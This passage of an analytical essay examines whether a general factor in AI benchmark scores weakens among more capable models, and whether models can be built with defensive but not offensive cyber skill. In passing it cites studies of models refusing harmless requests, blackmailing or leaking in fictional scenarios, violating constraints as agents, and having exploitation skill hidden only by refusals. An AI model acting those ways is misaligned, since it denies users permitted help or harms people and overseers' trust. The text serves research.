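Krakauer ran parallel analysis on the two middle periods and on all models together. In each case, it supported the first component but not the second. He didn't run it on the first and last periods, which have too few models.

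Two other results that he presents as signs of change are also weak. One is effective dimensionality, which is 1 divided by the sum of the components' squared shares of the variance. It equals 1 when one component has all the variance and 5 when five components have equal shares. He reports that it rose from 1.3 to 1.9 on five benchmarks as reasoning models entered the expanding window. But the shares he lists for all 19 models (90%, 6.6%, 1.9%, 0.9% and 0.6%) give 1.23, which he also reports elsewhere in the paper, and if that value is correct, effective dimensionality did not rise.

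The other is what he calls the "Great Rotation", a change in how much each benchmark counts towards the general component. Adding DeepSeek V3 turned the component's direction by 6.4 degrees. Removing this model from the complete set turns it by 5.6 degrees, so a single unusual model could explain the change. The rotation was also small in practice, since all five benchmarks ended with almost equal weights, between 0.44 and 0.46. These scores also don't test his explanation about tools, because the benchmarks were designed for models working without tools.

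### Release dates and the range of ability

Krakauer argues that progress over time can't explain the fall from 92% to 77%, because models released within six months of each other are practically contemporaries. But only the later period lasted six months; the earlier one lasted thirteen, when MATH scores were rising by 34 points a year according to his trend line. If releases were spread evenly, differences in release date would contribute about 4.7 times as much variance in the earlier period as in the later one.

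The longer period also included models of very different ability. Krakauer scales the general component from 0 for the weakest model to 100 for the strongest. In that period, Llama 2 70B Chat scores 0 and GPT-4 scores 58. In the last period, o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 both score 100. Correlations will usually be weaker among models so similar in general ability, even if nothing else about them has changed.

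If a narrower range of general ability explains the fall in the mean correlation r from 0.90 to 0.73, the standard deviation of general ability must have been about 1.8 times as large in the earlier period. This estimate assumes that loadings and specific variance stay the same, which makes the variance of the general factor proportional to r / (1 − r). That ratio falls from 9.0 to 2.7, so the variance would have to be 3.3 times as large in the earlier period. A difference of this size is quite plausible, because the periods differ in length and the earlier one includes both Llama 2 and GPT-4.

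The drop after Krakauer removed the time trend also looks like range restriction. A share of 90% on five benchmarks corresponds to a mean correlation of 0.875, so the general factor accounts for about 87.5% of each benchmark's variance. Release date accounts for 47% to 72%, with a midpoint of about 60%. If all of that is general variance, removing it leaves 27.5 percentage points of general variance and 12.5 of specific variance. The correlation would then be 0.69, close to the 0.71 Krakauer found.

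He regards the resulting share of 77% as the current state of the field, partly because it matches the share for April to September 2024. But the 77% is for all 19 models, including seven from the period when the share was 92%, so the match doesn't show that recent models have a weaker general factor than earlier ones.

Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own correlations, which have a median of 0.73 across all pairs of benchmarks. One of its measures, METR's time horizon (the length of task that a model can complete), includes scores for models from 2019 to 2025. Almost all benchmarks rank models that far apart in a similar order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, and benchmarks may rank models from such a short period differently.

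Grouping models by date also mixes ability with changes in how developers train them. If models trained to reason at length have more uneven skills than other models of the same ability, the general factor will be weaker in a later period even if ability has no effect on it. Krakauer asks whether the general factor has changed over time, which also matters, but the answer would not establish Spearman's law.

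His sample also contains fewer than 39 independent cases, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made 29 of the 39 models, and many of those are successive versions of the same product. If one family is good at coding and poor at science, including five of its versions counts this profile five times. This repetition could raise or lower the general factor's share, and it makes any estimate less certain than one from 39 independent models would be.

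### What near-perfect scores can do

Between the two middle periods, the average score on Krakauer's five benchmarks rose from 59% to 80%. MATH and GPQA Diamond were the hardest, so scores on the other three were presumably even higher. Krakauer knows that high scores can create a ceiling effect, but his comparison of the periods doesn't correct for it.

Suppose a single ability determines models' scores on two equally difficult benchmarks, apart from random errors of about 4 percentage points. The chance of solving a question follows the S-shaped curve of the Rasch model, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is ability minus difficulty. One more unit of ability then adds about 25 points to a score of 50% but fewer than 5 to a score of 95%.

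If ability has the same variance of 1 in both groups and we treat the curve as straight within each, the correlation between the benchmarks is 0.98 in the weaker group and 0.59 in the stronger one, even though none of the models specialised.

Researchers often convert scores to a logit scale, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the proportion of correct answers. This straightens the S-shaped curve, so that equal differences in ability produce equal differences in the converted score. But it also stretches the errors. An error of 4 points becomes 0.16 logits when the score is 50% and 0.84 when it is 95%, so the correlation in the stronger group is still 0.59. Researchers can recover the lost information only by using harder questions.

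Errors of this size or larger are realistic. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI obtained 55%, give or take 3 points, over 16 runs. Krakauer took most scores from developers' reports and filled gaps on this benchmark with Epoch AI's results, so the benchmark's scores were obtained in different ways. Differences like this hardly matter when comparing GPT-4 to Llama 2, but they can change the ranking of models of similar ability.

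A difference in difficulty could also explain the two clusters. For example, three models with abilities of 0, 2 and 4 would score 50%, 88% and 98% on two easy benchmarks of difficulty 0, and 2%, 12% and 50% on two hard benchmarks of difficulty 4. Scores rise most between the weakest and middle models on the easy benchmarks, and between the middle and strongest models on the hard ones.

The middle model scores 14 points above a straight line from the weakest model to the strongest on the easy benchmarks, and 14 points below it on the hard ones. Once we remove the general component, the easy benchmarks will therefore correlate positively with each other and negatively with the hard ones, producing two clusters even though the models differ in only one ability. Krakauer's execution cluster consists of grade-school arithmetic and short programming tasks, and his reasoning cluster consists of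 the two hardest benchmarks, so his clusters fit this explanation as well as his own.

He also found that after he removed the general component, seven of the ten correlations were negative and the average was −0.24. He interprets the persistent negative correlations as evidence of trade-offs between skills. But removing a component that weights K benchmarks equally makes each model's remainders sum to zero, so a model above its general level on some benchmarks must be below it on others. If the remainders have equal variance across benchmarks, their average correlation must be −1/(K − 1), or −0.25 for five benchmarks. The average is therefore not evidence of a trade-off, although the pattern of individual correlations may still be informative.

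Saturation doesn't explain why HumanEval's weight in the general component rose to 0.54 in the period from April to September 2024, slightly above an equal weight of 0.5. A benchmark that models have nearly mastered should have less weight. With only seven models, the rise may be due to chance.

Near-perfect scores can also make the general factor look stronger. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) analysed 134 AI agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. As the average success rate rose from 25% to 66%, effective dimensionality fell by 28%, as though the agents' results increasingly reflected a single ability. But effective dimensionality showed no trend on the 70 tasks whose variance had changed by less than 20%. A rise or fall in the general factor's share is therefore hard to interpret when many tasks have become easy.

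### Sorting models by ability

Sha and Zhao also split language models from a public leaderboard by ability, which appears to be the only such analysis. They ranked 4,576 open models by their average score on six benchmarks and calculated effective dimensionality for groups of 500 neighbouring models, moving 200 places up the ranking each time. Effective dimensionality fell from 2.65 among the weakest models to 1.40 in the upper middle of the ranking, then rose to 2.52 among the strongest. It was 1.66 across all the models.

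They conclude that scores become more positively correlated as models improve, except at the top, where different approaches to training produce more varied models. If so, most of the range contradicts Spearman's law and only the top supports it. The rise in effective dimensionality at the top is statistically clear in their data. When they repeatedly drew random samples from the upper-middle and top groups, it averaged 1.08 higher in the top group, with a 95% interval of 0.81 to 1.35.

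Effective dimensionality does not depend on whether correlations are positive or negative. Two benchmarks that correlate at 0.8 and two that correlate at −0.8 both give a value of 1.22. In the first case the dominant component is a general factor, but in the second it separates models that are better at one benchmark from models that are better at the other.

Ranking models by the average of the same six scores makes a contrast much more likely. If average scores followed a bell curve, their variance within a group of 500 models in the upper middle would be only about 1% of their variance in the population. The first component accounts for 76% of the variance in the population, so if it closely follows the average score, general variance would make up only about 3% of the variance in that group. The low value of 1.40 must then come mostly from a contrast, such as one between models that follow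 instructions well and models that are better at everything else.

The top 500 models cover a much wider range and would contain about 17% of the variance in average score. General variance would then make up about 35% of the group's variance. Adding a substantial general component to an existing contrast raises effective dimensionality, so its rise among the strongest models could reflect a more visible general factor, the opposite of how Sha and Zhao would have interpreted it.

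Sha and Zhao tried to rule out ceiling effects by rescaling each benchmark to the same variance within each group, and the decline became even clearer. But rescaling can't restore the general variance that was removed by ranking the models by average score. A better check would be to rank the models by one benchmark and analyse the other five, as psychologists have done with people. The intervals are also too narrow, because many open models are modified versions of the same few originals. Across all the benchmarks in their study, Sha and Zhao count more than 8,400 evaluated models but only about 700 families.

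Size is another way to separate models by capability without using their scores, since larger models are usually more capable. Sha and Zhao report one such comparison, for a selected group of 188 models. Scores on MATH correlated with those on MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories, at −0.68 among models with 14 to 35 billion parameters and at −0.30 among larger ones. The negative correlation was therefore weaker among the larger models, whereas we would expect it to be stronger if more capable models were more specialised. But this comparison covers only one pair of benchmarks.

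In the same example, the correlations depended heavily on which models were included. The group of 188 had no positive manifold, since six of the 15 pairs of benchmarks correlated negatively, including MATH and MuSR at −0.64. In the full population of 4,576, all 15 pairs correlated positively, with MATH and MuSR at about 0.5. Controlling for size in the 3,502 models whose size was known reduced that correlation to 0.32.

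Epoch AI's analysis of its own benchmark data combines models of every level of ability, so it doesn't show whether the general factor weakens among more capable ones. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of more and less capable language models that selects them by something other than the scores being analyzed.

### Why changes in rank are weak evidence

Recent models often rank differently on different benchmarks, which can look like evidence that the general factor has weakened. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (October 2026) ranks GLM-5.2 ninth of ten models for overall positive effects on users but first on an index of support for creativity. Across the ten models, rank correlations for the positive measures range from −0.57 to 0.98, with a median of 0.73.

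*Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 models as judges of other models' answers. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on one benchmark and nineteenth on another, while Minimax M2.7 moved from sixteenth to fifth. Only Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed in the top three on all three benchmarks.

These changes are compatible with a strong general factor. Two models with the same general ability are equally likely to be ahead on any benchmark, so their order will differ between two benchmarks half the time. If benchmarks correlate at 0.78, about the level in samples of recent models, the order will still differ about 17% of the time when one model leads by one standard deviation in general ability, and about 1% of the time when it leads by two. Leading models are close together in general ability, so their order should change often from one benchmark to another.

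Some changes come from small differences in score. On the benchmark where Llama 3.3 70B was fifth, the 21 judges' scores spanned only 13.5 percentage points, an average gap of less than one point between adjacent ranks. On the benchmark where it was nineteenth, the scores spanned 60.4 points. In *ImpactBench*, the correlation of −0.57 is for questions about money. GLM-5.2 succeeded on 34 of 54 attempts at these questions and Terra on 29. That difference is about one standard error, so a new set of questions could easily reverse it.

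Others come from how evaluators score the answers. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) compared two cybersecurity benchmarks that both ask models to rate the severity of software vulnerabilities. The benchmarks ranked the same ten models differently, with some moving by up to five places, partly because they used different rules for extracting and scoring answers. Yet one component accounted for 95% of the variance in the study's full table of tasks and models. Some of that share may reflect tasks that were difficult for every model, but unstable rankings and one very large component can still appear in the same data.

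Even large disagreements between rankings are weak evidence when only a few models are ranked. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) ranked five models by their performance in conversations in European languages and compared this ranking with others using Kendall's τ. This measure is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when half the pairs of models are in the same order and −1 when one ranking reverses the other. It was 0.60 for LMArena, where users vote for the better answer, 0.40 for GPQA Diamond and 0.00 for BrowseComp, which tests finding information on the web.

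Five models can be ordered in 120 ways, and 14 of these would agree with a given ranking at 0.60 or higher. A random ordering would therefore match LMArena this well about 12% of the time. A result of zero from five models also doesn't establish that the two skills are unrelated, and the study calls its figures descriptive.

Estimating a general factor requires the whole table of scores, including those for the many pairs of models that rank in the same order on every test. Testing Spearman's law also requires a comparison group of weaker models.

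### A fair test

A fair test would compare a group of more capable models with a group of less capable ones, with general ability varying about as much within each group. Researchers should assign models to the groups using benchmarks left out of the main analysis or the amount of computation used to train them. They could instead keep all the models in one analysis and let the loadings and specific variances change with ability, as Tucker-Drob and others have done for people.

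The models in each comparison should come from a short period. Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its general index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. If all models improved at this rate and were released evenly over time, differences in release date alone would produce a standard deviation in scores of about 8 points in a two-year sample and about 1 point in a three-month sample.

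The sample should also include only one model from each family, which is difficult within a short period because few developers release models trained from scratch in any one quarter. To detect a fall in the correlation between two benchmarks from 0.78 to 0.60 in four out of five attempts, researchers would need about 130 independent models in each group. Analysing many benchmarks together would reduce this number, but probably not to a dozen. A practical solution is to combine models from several short periods after subtracting each period's average scores, so that progress between periods doesn't add to the correlations.

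Each group of models needs questions that suit its ability, as Hernández-Orallo argued for earlier agents. On the S-shaped curve, the information a question provides about a model's ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of solving it. A question with a 95% chance of being solved provides about a fifth as much information as one with a 50% chance. Questions that models in the group solve between 20% and 80% of the time would be a reasonable choice. Epoch AI's curves relating benchmark scores to general capability could help identify suitable benchmarks, because benchmarks with shallow curves separate models over a wider range of capability than those with steep curves.

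The two groups would then answer partly different questions, so they need enough shared questions for researchers to put all the scores on one item-response scale. Like Tucker-Drob's, this scale would account for each question's difficulty. Researchers should set the rules for measuring difficulty in advance.

One evaluator should run all the models under the same conditions. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that the scores Epoch AI collects from outside sources generally weren't produced with the same scaffold, the software that manages a model's prompts and tools, for every model. The analysis needs equal care, because *Benchmark Agreement Testing Done Right* examined more than 40 benchmarks and found that often-overlooked choices of method can considerably change how well benchmarks seem to agree.

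Researchers can estimate how uncertain the result is by drawing thousands of random samples of families from each group, allowing the same family to appear more than once in a sample, and recalculating the difference between the groups' shares each time. The middle 95% of these differences gives a confidence interval. Drawing whole families prevents closely related models from making the interval too narrow. The method needs a reasonable number of families. It would be useless for the four models in Krakauer's last period, because more than 90% of the samples drawn from them would contain at most three different models.

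Finally, researchers should report specific variance in the units of the common scale alongside the general factor's share. As in the two-test model, a lower share would mean that more capable models have more uneven scores only if specific variance had grown. To test whether the unevenness reflects lasting differences in skill, researchers could randomly split each benchmark's questions in half and check whether a model's strengths on one set of halves reappear on the other. Gaps due to chance would not reappear.

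## Does a weaker general factor make a skewed model easier to build?

Call a model skewed if its developer has deliberately made it much stronger in some skills than in others, for example good at defending computer networks and poor at attacking them. If the general factor weakens as models improve, it is tempting to conclude that skewed models will become easier to build. That conclusion needs four premises:

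1. The general factor's share of the variance is lower among more capable models.
2. A lower share means that each model has wider gaps between its own skills.
3. The differences between existing models show what a developer could choose for a single model.
4. Models differ in the directions that matter, such as defensive against offensive skill.

If any of these is false, the argument fails, although skewed models might still become easier to build for some other reason.

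### Is the share falling, and are the gaps widening?

The main evidence for a falling share is Krakauer's comparison of periods, although a narrower range of ability among his later models could explain it. He also recalculated the share as he added models in order of release, and found a break in early 2024 that about 4 in 1,000 random reorderings would match. But he warns that neighbouring values in this sequence come from almost the same models, and that the test can't distinguish a change in structure from steady progress. A supporter can reply that the human evidence mostly points towards Spearman's law and that nobody has run a fair test on recent models. That is a good reason to run such a test before drawing a conclusion.

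If the share does fall, the best reason to expect wider gaps would be a bottleneck. For example, weak models might fail at everything because they lose track of long instructions. But the share can also fall while the gaps stay the same, as in the two-test model.

This matters because a developer needs a gap of a certain size. Suppose a model qualifies if its defensive score is at least 20 points above its offensive score, and that this difference is normally distributed across models with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10. About 2.3% of models then qualify. If models become more alike in general ability, the general factor's share of the variance falls, but 2.3% of models still qualify. If the variance of the difference doubles, 7.9% qualify.

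The general factor could weaken for one skill and not for another, as it did for knowledge but hardly for spatial thinking among the schoolchildren Tucker-Drob studied. If an extra unit of general capability adds 8 points to defence and only 4 to offence, two extra units raise defence by 8 points more than offence in every model, which would help defenders. But offence could just as easily gain more, and the developer couldn't choose which skill did.

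### One model's profile

A single system can be far better at some abilities than at others. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten domains, following the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of factor analyses of human test scores. Each domain is worth ten points.

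| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scores all ten points in mathematics and none for memory storage, the ability to learn new things and remember them. Full marks show only that it reached the standard of an educated adult, so the real gap may be wider than ten points.

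Whether the profile became more uneven as the total rose depends on the measure. The standard deviation of the ten scores grew from 2.7 to 3.1. But scores between 0 and 10 have the most room to spread when their average is near 5, and both models have slightly over 60% of the largest standard deviation possible for their average. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) takes another approach and varies how the domain scores are combined, using an exponent, p. The usual formula for an average of this kind is

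average = ((s₁^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and lower values of p give weak domains more influence. With p = 0.5, GPT-5 drops from 57% to 49% and GPT-4 from 27% to 15%. GPT-4 loses a much larger fraction of its score, so it is more uneven on this measure.

Two models can't establish a trend, and newer models may have different profiles. The gaps also don't help a developer who wants a purely defensive model, because attacking and defending a network both require knowledge, reading and reasoning, and GPT-5 scores at least 7 in all three. OpenAI presumably didn't intend to build a model that can't store memories. Its methods failed to produce that ability, which doesn't show that OpenAI could choose which abilities to leave out.

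### What differences between models can tell a developer

Existing models are evidence of what can be built. Any profile that somebody has already built is possible, and if two skills vary independently across many models, nothing obvious ties them together.

Correlations across models partly reflect what developers were trying to do. Krakauer points out that developers train on overlapping text from the internet and improve their models with the same well-known benchmarks in mind. A developer of a skewed model instead needs to know how much training in one skill improves another. Call this the transfer, t, and suppose that each unit of effort spent on defence adds 1 point to a model's defensive score and t points to its offensive score, and vice versa for effort spent on offence.

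If every developer divides its effort equally, each model has the same score for both skills, so the skills correlate perfectly across models, whatever t is. If one developer instead puts ten units of effort into defence and none into offence, its model scores 10 for defence and 1 for offence when t is 0.1, but 10 and 9 when t is 0.9. When transfer is low, a developer could therefore build a much more skewed model than the perfect correlation suggests.

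Differences between models can also overstate how easily a developer could build a model with one skill but not another. Suppose a large group of models are each exactly as good at exploiting security flaws as at finding them, and their scores on both skills average 50 with a standard deviation of 10. Half of them, chosen at random, then refuse to write exploits and score zero for exploitation. The two scores now correlate at only 0.19, even though every model still has both skills. Anyone who gets around the refusal can use their exploitation skill.

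The history of AI includes both high and low transfer between skills. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaGo, which was superhuman at the board game go and could do nothing else. Language models trained on ordinary web text, by contrast, overtook specialised programs on many language tasks at once. Epoch AI takes developers' heavy spending on specialised training data as a sign that transfer is now limited, though that data might also improve other skills. It proposes testing models on an unusual task they haven't trained on, to see whether scores still follow general capability. But outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't tell which tasks would be unusual.

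### How safety benchmarks relate to general capability

A developer who could copy any existing profile would still need models to differ in a useful direction. Safety benchmarks seem a natural place to look for such differences. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) extracted the first principal component of 26 chat models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks. This component accounted for 71% of the variance. They then correlated the models' rankings on it with their rankings on each safety benchmark, reversing scales where necessary so that higher scores always meant safer models.

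| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| Resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round refusals (three tests) | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Behaving ethically in text-based games | −0.50 |
| Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
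| Lacking hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity (three tests) | −0.81 to −0.88 |

The ethics and misconception tests mostly measure capability. Presenting gains on such tests as progress in safety is called "safetywashing". For a skewed model, the correlations for hazardous knowledge matter most. They are negative because the scale is reversed, and they mean that more capable models know more dangerous facts. In cybersecurity the correlation is −0.86, so general capability accounts for about 74% of the variance in the models' ranks, and some of the rest must be noise. Still, this doesn't show that keeping such knowledge out is hard, because we would expect a similar correlation if few developers had tried.

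In a broader comparison, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, eight of which they later dropped as uninformative or too sensitive to answer format. Rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely associated with capability rankings than with one another. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the association was negative, so models with higher capability scores tended to score lower on those tests. The findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for later ones.

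Refusal was an exception. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Desai and colleagues found that a statistical model with one shared trait poorly predicted answers to the two kinds of test, and inferred that they need separate traits. But that statistical model can't represent scores that move in opposite directions, a limitation they acknowledge when discussing privacy. A single dimension of caution, from models that answer almost anything to models that refuse anything doubtful, could produce the same result, and it wouldn't separate protective from dangerous skill.

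They also didn't remove the general factor before comparing benchmarks, though they suggest doing so in future work. Some of the remaining similarity between benchmarks might come from the tests' format, since benchmarks graded by a language model resembled one another more than benchmarks on the same subject did.

A smaller study did adjust for capability, using a combined score on two knowledge tests. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that this score correlated at 0.60 with success on multi-step retail tasks, but at only 0.08 with resisting jailbreaks and −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. The last correlation weakened to −0.16 when they expanded the sample from 21 models to 40. Models with similar knowledge differed in safety by developer, which suggests that developers' choices matter, though the study included only a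 few models from each.

Wang and colleagues also show that a small sample can suggest a trade-off that disappears in a larger one. Among seven models, those better at recognising harmless behaviour completed more harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64 between the two safety scores. Among 18 models, the correlation was 0.02.

The safety tests that are largely independent of capability also don't form a dimension of their own. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) found that many of them correlate very little with one another, except for the three jailbreak tests. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared older and newer models from nine product families on 40 scenarios. Violations became rarer in five families and more common in four, so safe behaviour doesn't consistently improve with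 capability from one generation to the next.

These results give some support to the idea that a developer can choose how a model behaves. But the argument about skewed models is about skills, and a model that refuses to write an exploit may still be able to write one.

### Does anything separate defensive from offensive skill?

*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing this. It has 430 tasks on existing security flaws, each divided into explaining the flaw, writing a proof of concept that demonstrates it, and exploiting it. Security experts rated how far each proof of concept would take an attacker towards a working attack. Three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, rarely refused and succeeded on 62–68% of the safe requests and 59–64% of the risky ones.

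Similar success rates don't prove that the skills are linked, because the safe and risky tasks may differ in difficulty and three models are too few for a useful correlation. But none of the three has the gap between safe and risky success rates that a defensive model would need. The closed models, available only through their developers' services, are harder to interpret. Five of the seven refused every risky request and 28–62% of the safe ones, so their scores reflect caution as well as skill.

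In a further experiment, two open-weight models tried to write exploits with and without a proof of concept to start from. Starting with the most dangerous kind of proof raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's successes from 15 to 26 out of 27, and MiMo V2.6 Pro's from 21 to 26. This is partly true by definition, since such a proof already gives an attacker most of what they want. On nine flaws where the proof only showed that an attacker could reach the faulty code, neither model ever succeeded. So there may be a real boundary between safer and more dangerous work, but it falls within a task that both defenders and attackers do.

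*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a July 2026 test of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, by the British and American governments' AI institutes. Kimi K3 achieved arbitrary code execution, the most severe result of an exploit, on none of 41 tasks. The most capable closed models, with their system-level safeguards switched off, averaged 20. This result might seem to show that offensive skill can lag behind a model's other abilities.

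However, a general lag could explain this. On the Rasch curve, if one model has a 50% chance of solving each task, a model four units less able has a chance of about 2% and should solve fewer than one of 41 tasks on average. To establish a skew, we would also need to know how Kimi K3 does on defensive tasks of similar difficulty.

The residual dimensions found in broader batteries don't settle the matter either. Epoch AI's second component contrasts multi-step work with vision and very hard mathematics, while Krakauer's clusters separate reasoning from execution. Attackers and defenders alike need reasoning and multi-step work. A supporter of the argument can fairly reply that these batteries had no separate tests of defence and offence, so they couldn't have revealed a dimension separating the two even if one exists.

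### Building a skewed model while the general factor stays strong

A strong general factor across a population of models doesn't prevent a developer from building a skewed one. Larger cars tend to have both more powerful engines and more luggage space, but a manufacturer can still put a powerful engine in a two-seater. Savants exist even though the human population has a strong general factor. A developer needs only one model with the right profile, and can aim for that profile instead of drawing a model at random.

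One way to get a skewed model is to build a specialised one. In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026) report that when a model specialised for defence flagged code as vulnerable, it was right about nine times in ten (a precision of 0.904). It wrongly flagged 9.7% of safe code, compared with 10–50% for leading general models, and it ran on a single graphics processor. The researchers work for a company and argue for specialised models, so these results need independent confirmation. Finding vulnerable code is also an attacker's first step, so a better detector could also help attackers.

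Another way to build a skewed model is to remove skills from a general one. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes filtering individual tokens (words or parts of words) out of the training text instead of whole documents. The method reportedly becomes more effective with scale and is hard to undo with further training. If so, skewed models could become easier to build as models grow, even if the general factor gets stronger.

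But the paper also calls such filtering a blunt instrument, because it can't remove the knowledge that directly improves a dangerous capability without also removing related knowledge. This is a serious drawback in cybersecurity, where defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

Anthropic tried to hold back the cyber capabilities of a commercial model, Claude Opus 4.7, in April 2026. Its announcement, reproduced in *Anthropic releases Opus 4.7*, mentions efforts to "differentially reduce" these capabilities during training. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* reports gains in other areas, including biomolecular reasoning. The blogger thezvi writes in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that the model was ahead of Opus 4.6 in general but similar to it in cyber skill.

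This is what a partial success would look like. But cyber skill might have stayed flat anyway. To find out, we would need a version of Opus 4.7 trained the same way but without the intervention.

Developers could also control who uses a model instead of skewing its capabilities. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) recommends differential access, in which developers give defenders priority in using powerful cyber capabilities. Developers would still have to distinguish between capabilities, because an agent that excels at detecting threats and one that excels at writing exploits help different people.

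We would learn more about skewed models from experiments than from further correlations. A developer could train pairs of models that differ only in how much offensive material they learn from, and test both models on defence and offence with refusals switched off. The comparison would show how much defensive skill a model loses when it loses a given amount of offensive skill. The developer should then give the weaker attacker a little offensive training. If the skill returns quickly, the original training probably hid it without removing much of it.

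Repeating this with models of different sizes would directly test the argument's conclusion. If larger models can have a wider gap, in constant units, for the same loss of defensive skill, then skewed models are becoming easier to build. To find out whether a weaker general factor is the reason, researchers would have to repeat the test on several model families and measure the general factor in each. If the gap widens just as much in families where the general factor stays strong, something else is responsible, such as better filtering.
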